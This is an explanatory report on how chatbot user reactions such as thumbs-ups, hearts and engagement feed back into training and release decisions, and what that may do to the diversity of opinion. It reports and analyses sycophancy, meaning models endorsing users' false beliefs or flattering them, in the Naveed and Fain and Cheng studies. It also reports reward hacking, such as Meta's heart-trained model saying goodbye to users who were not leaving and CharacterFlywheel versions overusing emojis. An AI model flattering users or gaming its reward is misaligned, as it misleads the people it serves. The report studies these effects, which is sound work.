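# Feedback loops from user agreement signals in deployed language models, and their effect on the diversity of opinion

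## How user reactions return to a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini answers questions using a large language model, which is a statistical model of text with a very large number of adjustable values. The deployer, the organisation that runs the chatbot for the public, records how people use it. An agreement signal is any recorded behaviour that the deployer reads as a sign that the user liked or accepted a reply, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two candidate answers, a follow-up question or a visit the next day. A deliberate rating is called explicit feedback, while behaviour the user did not mean as a rating, such as copying a reply or rephrasing a question, is called implicit feedback.

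Deployers use agreement signals to train new versions of a model and to decide which version to release. If people tend to reward replies that agree with them, the model may come to agree more, and its users may change their views. The next round of training would then draw on the reactions of people the model has already influenced, forming a feedback loop. Researchers have mostly studied the parts of this loop one at a time.

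### How developers build and update a chatbot

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly guess the next word in an enormous quantity of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early guesses are close to random. After each guess, software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that likely continuations get higher probabilities.

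A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), one of Meta's large pretrained models continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its output starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. In the second stage, developers therefore train the model on examples of good replies, written by people or earlier models, until it reliably produces similar replies.

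Reinforcement learning comes third. The model writes replies to a prompt, a procedure scores them, and software adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring replies more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can score replies by checking the answer. No program can check whether a condolence note strikes the right tone or whether advice on a disputed policy is fair, so for such cases developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how a person would rate a reply. The reward model can then score far more replies than people could read.

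Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the usual rule for turning choices into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. If reply A has score $r_A$ and reply B has score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices people made. The formula has no term for truth, so a high score means that people preferred that kind of reply, for whatever reason.

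RLHF was the technique behind the first ChatGPT, but Lambert describes it as now just one part of what developers do after pretraining. Developers also weigh user reactions against other scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists scores for correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the reply. How much user reactions change a model thus depends on the weight the developer gives them, which can change from one update to the next.

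### Paid annotators and ordinary users

Human feedback can come from paid annotators or from members of the public who use the chatbot. Annotators read pairs of replies, usually to questions someone else asked, and judge them by written guidelines. Users ask questions for their own reasons and can rate a reply by tapping a button, but usually don't.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta argue for learning from users' reactions, because annotators stand in for preferences that researchers have defined, while everyday users have other goals and values. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply in the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, as about one message in a thousand did. (A heart is explicit feedback, since the user taps it on purpose, although the paper classes it as implicit.) Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the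 reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper ones. Annotators can be instructed to credit a proper refusal, but users receive no such instructions. The researchers used annotators' ratings for the helpfulness and safety scores, and users' hearts for a third score.

The difference between annotators and users matters most for sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user beyond what the facts or merits support. A user has good reason to enjoy a reply that says they are right, while an annotator comparing two replies to someone else's question has little reason to enjoy reading that.

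Researchers define sycophancy differently. Shapira and colleagues need something they can count, so they restrict it to endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, include affirmation of the person as well as of their claims. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user but still flatters them. The narrow definition is easier to test, but it leaves out most political and moral questions, where there is often no agreed fact. Those questions require the broad definition, and someone has to judge how much agreement the merits support.

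### One exchange, followed through five links

Suppose a city council is debating a 3% limit on yearly rent rises. A tenant tells a chatbot that the limit is obviously the right policy and asks if she has missed anything. The chatbot replies that she has understood the issue well and gives several arguments for the limit. A more balanced reply would also have included the argument that some owners might respond by letting fewer flats.

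The exchange is invented, but replies like this one are fairly common. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan and Fore (2026) put 220 contested questions to six language models. On public policy, three models adopted and amplified the user's initial position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. The reply the tenant gets therefore depends a good deal on which chatbot she uses. The study does not establish whether user reactions made the models behave this way, but they could do so through a cycle with five links.

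**The user reacts.** The tenant taps the thumbs-up and then asks for a letter to her councillor based on the reply. The tap is explicit feedback and the request is implicit feedback.

**The deployer records the reaction.** In the Meta data, each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a one or a zero for whether the user had left a heart. The tenant's conversation could become a similar example, which would include the opinion she stated and her thumbs-up, but not her reason for giving the thumbs-up.

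**The deployer infers what she liked.** This is a guess, even when a reward model makes it automatically from millions of rows. She may have liked the clear layout, the speed, or hearing that she was right. The thumbs-up is evidence of approval, a favourable reaction to the reply, but much weaker evidence of acceptance, which would mean that she came to believe or act on what the reply told her. She favoured the limit before she opened the app, so the reply had little to persuade her of.

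**The model, or the choice of model, changes.** Imagine that after many such rows the reward model scores the agreeing reply one point above the balanced one. Shapira and colleagues write the ideal result of the training step as

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\beta r},$$

where $r$ is the reply's score and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes toward high scores and away from the starting model. Real training methods approximate this. If the model originally gave the two replies equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ it gives the agreeing one 73% of the time. With $\beta = 3$ the figure is 95%. A moderate lean among the people who rate can in this way become something close to a rule in the model.

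When a tenant gives a thumbs-up to a reply that supports rent limits, the model could learn that users like replies favouring rent limits, or that they like replies that take their side. If a landlord later complains about the limit, a model that learned the first pattern would give him the case for it, while one that learned the second would tell him his complaint is justified. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, make the same distinction between a model that shifts toward its audience for everybody and one that adapts to what it can tell about each user. Ratings from a mixed population could produce some of both.

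**The changed model may in turn change users' opinions.** A tenant may come back surer of her opinion about rents, while her neighbour, who had none, may form one after asking the same chatbot. Both then rate its replies, and their new reactions start the cycle again. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) points out that developers can treat preference data as independent evidence of what people value, even though the model has already influenced the people who supply it. Users can likewise take the model for an impartial third party, even though it has been learning from them. Both groups can then mistake an opinion that has come back through the loop for new evidence in its favour.

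A deployer's ordinary records are least helpful for the fifth link. A log records that the tenant returned and what she typed. To find out whether the chatbot changed her mind, the deployer would have to measure her opinion before and after she used it, and compare her with similar people who had used a different chatbot or none.

### Three routes from reactions to replies

Training is the slowest route. Developers use reactions to train a reward model, which then helps adjust the chatbot's weights. The change affects everyone who uses the new version, including people who never rated anything.

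Release decisions can have a similar effect even if no ratings enter the training data. Before a launch, deployers commonly run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Han and colleagues split users among three versions of a model, each of which answered at least a million prompts, and counted the hearts users gave. OpenAI described trying each promising candidate on a small number of users and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If one candidate flatters the tenant, the other gives her the balanced reply, and people like her rate the first more highly, the deployer may release the flattering one even though nobody set out to train for agreement. A reward model can also help screen candidates before any user sees them. Han and colleagues used one to score candidate models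 on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and proposed holding back any release predicted to earn fewer hearts.

Some chatbots also have a personal memory, which stores notes on what a user has told them and adds these notes to the model's input in later conversations, without changing the model's weights. If the tenant's notes record that she supports the rent limit, the answer to her next question about housing may favor her view from the start. This route can act within a day and affects only her. It doesn't require a rating, since a stated opinion or an approving follow-up is enough to create a note. OpenAI reported that memory had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

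OpenAI's account covers all three routes because it explains a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 for being too agreeable.

### Scale, and two opposed fears

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Even if only one user in a thousand left one rating a week, the company would collect 1.2 million ratings weekly. A single decision about weights or releases also changes the advice received by people who would otherwise have asked many different friends, neighbours and professionals, each with their own slant. A chatbot that always agrees can therefore mislead far more people than a friend who does the same. The loop can also repeat quickly, since GPT-4o alone received five major updates in roughly its first year.

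Critics of the loop fear two nearly opposite outcomes. One is homogenisation, in which people's views become more alike. If everybody consults the same few models, and those models learn from everybody's pooled reactions, opinion might drift toward whatever the models currently favour, and unusual views might fade. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this could end in lock-in, a lasting state in which one belief dominates and new evidence no longer dislodges it.

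The other fear is entrenchment, in which people's views grow more extreme, more confident or harder to change because a chatbot tells them what they already think. Cheng and colleagues warn that because users prefer sycophantic models, engagement figures and training could together keep reinforcing sycophancy. Törnberg and colleagues add that if Democrats and Republicans favour different companies' chatbots, and each chatbot learns from its own users, the chatbots could diverge and give people even more reason to choose by party.

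The first fear is that the tenant and the landlord will end up with the same opinion of the rent limit, and the second is that they will hold their original opinions more strongly. The two can also overlap. Qiu and colleagues expect people to grow more confident as their opinions converge, and they argue that fitting a model to each user would only replace one echo chamber for everybody with a small one for each person.

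## What an agreement signal shows about a user

Chat and coding products can record many user actions besides the tenant's thumbs-up and her request for a letter. The table lists the main ones, how a deployer might interpret each, and what else could have caused it.

| Signal | What a deployer may take it to mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The reply was good or bad | The user liked the layout, or disliked true but unwelcome news |
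| Heart or other emoji | The reply pleased the user | The user enjoyed a joke in an otherwise poor reply |
| Choice between two replies | The chosen reply is better | The user picked the shorter one to get back to work |
| Asking for a new version | The first reply failed | The user wants several versions to compare |
| Rephrasing the question | The model misunderstood | The user has thought of a better question |
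| Copying the reply | The reply was useful | The user is sending it to a friend to check, or to mock |
| Accepting a suggested edit | The edit is right | The user accepts everything and repairs it later |
| A long conversation | The user is absorbed | The user still has no answer |
| Returning the next day | The user values the chatbot | The user's job requires it |
| A satisfaction label from a second model | The user was satisfied | The user was being polite, or sarcastic |

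OpenAI and Meta have used several of these signals. Han and colleagues also related heart reactions to retention, the share of users who come back. Coding assistants collect an unusually clear record because the programmer has to accept or reject each suggested edit.

Some signals require more guessing by the deployer than others. A thumbs-up shows that the user reacted favourably, but the deployer has to guess which feature of the reply prompted the reaction. If the signal is a long conversation, the deployer has to guess whether the user reacted favourably at all.

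### Reading reactions in the next message

Most users never rate anything, but nearly all of them either write another message or stop. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to learn from this behavior in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They point out that ordinary users may not want to bother giving ratings, or may give unreliable ones. They also mention earlier work that used the retry rate, or how often users ask for another reply, as a rough measure of engagement.

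The data consisted of 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot for casual conversation, from August 2022 to January 2023. The researchers labelled each message good or bad according to what the user did next. Under one rule, a message was good if the user replied at all. Another required a reply of at least five words, or twenty in a stricter version. Other rules used a second model to judge whether the reply was positive or joyful, and also required at least five words because that model performed poorly on very short messages.

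For each rule, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the label from the chatbot's message and the conversation before it. They then generated 20 candidate replies to each user and kept the one with the highest predicted score. Paid workers compared these replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones.

Choosing replies likely to draw a response of twenty words or more gave a 12-point lead over ordinary BlenderBot, measured as the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. Choosing for joy gave a 9.5-point lead, while choosing for any response at all left the chatbot one point behind. About 17% of ordinary BlenderBot replies contained something controversial, compared with 24.5% under the any-response rule and 8.5% under the joy rule. Unfriendly replies rose from 9% to 12.5% under both the any-response and twenty-word rules, and fell to 6% under the joy rule.

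Pang and colleagues suspect that the chatbot was provoking people into writing back, and they acknowledge that a long message may be a tirade against the bot. The joy rule also has a drawback, since a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious conversations about injustice. BlenderBot was small and built for chat, so the percentages may not apply to a current assistant giving advice. A current language model would also interpret follow-up messages much better than the 2023 classifiers did, but it would still have only the user's words, and people often write things they don't mean.

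### Approval, acceptance and belief

Engagement is how much somebody uses a chatbot, measured in messages, minutes or days. Satisfaction is the user's judgement that a conversation gave them what they came for. Approval means the user liked a particular reply, and acceptance means they came to believe it or act on it. Belief is whatever the user thinks is true at a given moment, however they came to think so.

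Approving of a response and agreeing with the position it argues for usually go together, so they are easy to confuse. For example, a landlord who opposes a rent limit might ask for the best case for it, get a fair, well-organised argument, and give it a thumbs-up without changing his mind. A deployer that treats the thumbs-up as evidence of persuasion would wrongly conclude that he now supports the limit.

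A user who objects to an argument three times, gets the same answer each time, and types "ok, fine" may have changed his mind, or he may have had to leave. A second model labelling the transcript could reasonably mark the disagreement as resolved in either case. A user who ends every conversation with "thanks, that's helpful" out of politeness produces the same text as someone who was helped.

A user who comes back every evening for long arguments with the model scores high on engagement. But he doesn't approve of anything he reads, and he may grow more confident in the opposite view each time.

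People can also accept an AI's advice without recording any approval. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The questions were deliberately ones on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped declining. They were correct about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. The effect appeared even when the advice was displayed without anyone asking for it. Paying people for accuracy and penalising errors made them follow the advice less, though they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.

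Participants may have copied answers into the quiz for convenience, but their rise in confidence suggests that many believed what they copied. Marcoccia and colleagues could measure acceptance because they had a comparison group that did not receive the advice. Ordinary chatbot logs have no such group and might contain only a question and a reply.

### When the people who rate differ from the people who don't

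Ratings are scarce, as with heart reactions at Meta, and users choose whether to give them. If the users who give ratings differ from those who don't, the ratings can be misleading about users as a whole.

Suppose an app shows 10,000 users two replies about a rent limit, one that agrees with the user and one that is balanced, and asks which is better. 6,000 users prefer the balanced reply and 4,000 prefer the agreeing one. Only 1% of the first group answer, compared with 3% of the second, because being told they were right makes people in the second group more willing to respond. The deployer therefore receives 60 votes for the balanced reply and 120 for the agreeing one, so two thirds of the votes go to the reply that only 40% of users prefer.

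In general, if a share $p$ of users prefer the agreeing reply and answer at rate $a$, while the rest answer at rate $b$, the agreeing reply's share of the votes is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

It wins whenever $a/b$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$. In this example, its supporters need only be more than one and a half times as likely to answer as everybody else.

More users would only make the deployer more certain of the same wrong result. With ten million users, the agreeing reply would get 120,000 votes and the other reply 60,000. A reward model fitted to these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula would put the agreeing reply 0.69 points ahead, whereas votes from everybody would put it 0.41 points behind. Suppose a model starts out giving the two replies equally often and is trained with the ideal rule from the previous section, with $\beta = 3$. It would then give the agreeing reply 89% of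 the time if trained on the raters' votes, but 23% of the time if trained on everybody's.

Pollsters face a similar problem and correct for it by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. That works when they know who is missing. In this example, weighting by age or country might not help, because the people who answer differ from the rest in the preference the deployer is trying to measure. The deployer could instead pick a small random sample of users and try to get an answer from nearly all of them, for instance by paying them.

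Implicit signals avoid some of this, since users produce them without deciding to. But someone who has fifty conversations a week produces fifty times as many signals as someone who has one, so heavy users can dominate the data unless the deployer weights each user equally.

### Whether users approve of agreement

In an experiment, researchers can ask every participant for a rating, so the ratings don't come only from people who choose to give one. They can also control how agreeable the chatbot is, to test whether people approve of a reply because it agrees with them.

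*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an early study by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, found that both human judges and reward models were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's opinion. They also chose a persuasively written sycophantic answer over a correct one often enough to matter, and optimising replies for the reward model's scores sometimes made them less accurate. This account follows the summary in Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("People are the ones who choose AI that agrees").

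Lee also describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants chose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its ordinary settings. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, were keener to use it again and enjoyed the conversation more. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

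A deployer that counted words would have preferred the challenging chatbot, and one that counted return visits would probably have preferred the validating one. The same users could therefore push a model in opposite directions, depending on which of their actions the deployer rewarded. These results call for some caution because each person had a single conversation about one kind of problem, and Lee reports the direction of the differences but not their size. Hall and Hart also did not measure whether people made better decisions, which is different from feeling that they had learned something.

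Users can mark a chatbot down for sycophancy only if they notice it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions of the model as objective at the same rate (Stanford University, 2026). The sycophantic replies also made people want to keep using the model.

### Four versions of one chatbot

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared agreement, accuracy and approval across four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Naveed and Fain created three of the versions with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation.

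The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The soft-sycophantic version was told to affirm the user first and raise concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic version was told to agree even when it had doubts, and never to tell users they were wrong. The baseline was the model as supplied, with no added instructions.

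Before involving any users, the researchers ran standard tests on the four versions. On the NLP Survey, a set of questions in which the user first states an opinion, the objective version agreed with the user 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the hard-sycophantic version 89.5%. Each question had two possible answers, so 50% would mean no lean toward the user. The baseline leaned toward the user without being told to. The next table gives other test results and shows what happened to people's opinions in the first user study.

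| Result | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general knowledge questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct after a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Replies that affirmed the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Replies that accepted the user's assumptions | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Conflicts in which it told each side they were not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
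| Discussions after which the user's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions after which the user's confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

All four did about equally well on general knowledge questions when users didn't press them, but they differed once users pushed back. The two sycophantic versions affirmed users equally often, but the hard one was much more likely to tell both parties to a quarrel that they had done nothing wrong. On one test, the baseline was at least as bad as either of them. When users said they really liked a piece of work, it nearly always became more positive about it.

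In the first user study, 200 people in the United States each used one version of the chatbot to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Before and after each discussion, they gave their opinion and their confidence in it on five-point scales. They also rated the chatbot.

The objective version, which best resisted false claims in testing, averaged 3.66 out of 5 for treating the user's viewpoint respectfully, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. After adjusting for the topic and people's starting opinions, confidence and familiarity, Naveed and Fain estimated that it scored 0.71 to 0.81 points lower than the other three versions on respect and 0.47 to 0.64 points lower on satisfaction. People also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly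 higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust.

This is evidence about the first link in the feedback loop, how users react, since nobody trained a model on the ratings. A deployer choosing among the four versions by satisfaction would reject the objective one but have no clear reason to pick one more sycophantic than the baseline. That suggests user ratings might keep a model at its present level of agreement more than they raise it. The evidence for a ceiling is fairly weak, though. The study had only about 50 people per version, and a deployer with millions of ratings could detect and act on a difference too small for this study to show. The baseline also averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for a higher score.

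People changed their opinion rating after roughly 37% of discussions, and this share barely differed between versions, even though they rated the objective version much lower. But people who talked to the objective version shifted about a third of a point further toward disagreeing with the proposal than baseline users did. Depending on where they began, this could move them away from their first opinion or deeper into it. They were also more likely to lose confidence, although the difference among the four versions on this measure was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

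Engagement did not follow approval either. With every version, participants averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 exchanges per discussion, counting one user message and one reply as an exchange. This is a poor guide to ordinary use, because ordinary users can close the app whenever they are annoyed, while these participants were paid and told to complete at least four exchanges. Some stopped sooner because of a fault in the interface.

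A second study tested whether the less popular version produced better work. Each of 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, then revised them using a chatbot's feedback. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. An AI grader that was not told which version had given the feedback rated the emails as improving by similar amounts in all four groups. The emails were easy to write, and most participants described their English as advanced, so there may have been little for honest criticism to fix.

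The ratings could mean that people disliked being contradicted by the objective version or that they disliked its brisk tone. Its instructions included "Skip unnecessary praise and filler", while the hard-sycophantic version was told to be warm and supportive. Naveed and Fain say that their design cannot separate the two explanations. They also measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of policy, so they did not show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

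In training, it seems hard to reward friendliness without also rewarding agreement. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) reports that chatbots trained for a warmer tone became as much as 30% less accurate, and were 40% more likely to support a user's mistaken belief. A user who gives a thumbs-up only for a reply's kind tone may therefore still help produce a model that agrees with mistakes.

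## Training a model on user reactions

Several companies have trained chatbots on their users' reactions and published the results. These studies, along with experiments on simulated users, cover the middle of the feedback loop, where a deployer infers what users liked and changes the model to match. They provide much less evidence on whether the changed models then changed anyone's opinions.

### Early chatbots trained for engagement

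Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained models on user reactions, though the models were far weaker than today's. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 experimental chatbots, then scored them for signs of enjoyment, such as positive sentiment, long conversations and the number of times the person typed "ha". They also gave the chatbots points for asking questions, because good listeners do. They trained new models on these scores and put them online to talk to people.

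Models trained only to raise the score asked a question in every turn and always wrote as much as the software allowed, producing sentences such as "where did you say to me?" The researchers fixed this by penalising models whose language differed too much from the original model's, a method that developers still use. The penalised models wrote intelligible sentences and became polite and cheerful. People reacted to them more positively than to the original chatbot, but didn't rate the conversations as any better.

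Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, applied the idea to Chai, a commercial app where people chat with characters such as friends, mentors or fictional people. Their software labelled a reply as good if the user kept talking afterwards or didn't ask for a different version. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. This method didn't change the chatbot's own weights.

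The best reward models made conversations up to 70% longer, but larger gains in conversation length did not always bring larger gains in retention. In a thirty-day test, choosing replies that kept users talking lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. Choosing replies that users were unlikely to reject lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two criteria raised retention by 30.3%. Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of them were the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length. Neither team measured whether its chatbots had started agreeing with users more.

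### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

Han and colleagues changed the weights of the model in Meta AI, a general assistant, using users' heart reactions as explicit feedback.

To choose a signal, the researchers checked which reactions on a new user's first day correlated with retention, defined as being active again 8 to 14 days later. They adjusted for factors such as how many prompts the user had sent and how often they had generated images. Each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

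These links are weak. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so an 8% rise in the odds would take a user from a 50% chance of staying to about 52%. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate. Hearts also may not cause anyone to stay, since people who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

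The low rate also makes hearts hard to learn from. A classifier that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time. The researchers therefore raised the share of hearted replies in their training data to 10%, or 100,000 out of a million examples. This makes the classifier's scores much higher than the real rate, but they can still show which of two replies is more likely to get a heart.

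The classifier was a version of Llama 3, Meta's own language model, with 8 billion parameters and an added output for the probability $p$ that a reply gets a heart. With $y = 1$ for a heart and $y = 0$ for none, its loss on each example was

$$L = -[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,].$$

If the classifier predicts a 10% chance of a heart and the user leaves one, the loss is 2.30. If the user doesn't, the loss is 0.11. Training lowers the average loss by raising $p$ for replies like those that got hearts and lowering it for the rest.

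The Bradley-Terry method compares two replies to the same prompt, so differences between users and topics cancel out. Hearts come from separate conversations, and a heart doesn't directly show whether the user liked the last reply, an earlier one or just the chance to chat. Han and colleagues estimated the effect of losing the paired comparison by discarding one reply from each pair in an older dataset. Accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only about 3%. But this test was easier than the real task, because each label still came from someone who had compared two replies to one prompt.

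On new conversations, the classifier scored a random hearted reply above a random unhearted one 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it toward the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while the weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline model, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

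### What the model learned from hearts

Before training on hearts, the researchers tested the classifier on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average score for each version's replies correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when that version went live. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. But none of those versions had been trained to raise the score, and a model trained to raise it might produce replies that score well but don't please users. The A/B test of the three new models checked for this.

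| Result | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from real users | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The classifier's heart score rose by 18% for the moderate model and 33% for the aggressive one. Actual hearts also rose, but by somewhat less, so the classifier overstated the gains.

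Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the aggressive model's drop of 0.25 points means an annotator would choose the baseline's reply about 56% of the time.

Replies barely changed in length, but they became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

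Some of the change was reward hacking, where a model raises its score in ways its designers didn't want. Users often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive model started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it wished them well and said "bye" over and over. Both heart-trained models also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

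The goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% rise in hearts, though. About 2% of replies gained a "bye", and if each of those became twice as likely to get a heart, the total would rise by about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone.

How often a chatbot asks questions depends on which signal it is trained on. When Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot replies for their chance of getting any response, the share that asked the user for information rose from 32.5% to 47.5%. A deployer that rewards hearts instead can end up with a chatbot that wraps up conversations.

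Han and colleagues measured tone and reactions, but not anyone's opinions or how often the model agreed with users. The models trained on heart reactions may have agreed with users more often, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training for warmth has this side effect, but Meta's results can't confirm it.

### Checking the 28% gain

With a million prompts each, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts and the aggressive model about 1,280. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{1000 + 1280} \approx 48$ hearts. The gain of 280 is 5.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about four times in a billion. The moderate model's gain of 97 hearts is only 2.1 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about 3 times in 100.

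But Meta assigned users to the three models, and one user can send many prompts. Someone who gives hearts often may leave dozens, all in the same group. If everyone who gave hearts gave $k$ of them, the standard error would be $\sqrt{k}$ times larger. The 28% gain would just miss the usual 5% threshold for significance at nine hearts each, and the 9.7% gain would miss it at two. The larger gain would probably still be significant in a test that counted users instead of prompts, but the smaller one might not be.

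### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another, longer-running Meta project, on the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025 and released the last eight to the public. It used conversations with one version as training material for the next.

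The main reward came from paid annotators, but they were told to rank replies by how engaging they were. The team then ran week-long A/B tests that measured how often and how much users engaged. Seven of the eight public versions beat the one they were compared with, by up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second. Between the first version and the last, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%.

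Version 12 was the exception, with engagement falling by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, more often than for any successful version, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that a model has learned the reward model's quirks.

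Nie and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or leave a thumbs-up, but judged them unsuitable as direct rewards. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave it at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which taught the classifier to reward flattery. The researchers compare this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. They still used both classifiers to help select replies for the training data, so users' reactions continued to affect the weights, but less directly.

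A new version of a model can pick up an older version's habits even when training doesn't reward them. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis in a reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. If an older version wrote those turns, the new version has its habits as examples to copy.

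Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply 72.5% of the time on that month's data, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%. The users' requests, the characters and the chatbot had all changed, so the drop in accuracy isn't evidence that the chatbot had changed what people wanted. But it does explain why a deployer would keep collecting new reactions, which continues the feedback loop.

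### Retraining every few hours

Some loops now run much faster. Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people using its current model, turns them into rewards and releases an updated model every five hours. At that rate, it can release more than 30 updates in the week Meta spends on one A/B test. For Tab, a feature that suggests edits as a programmer types, Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

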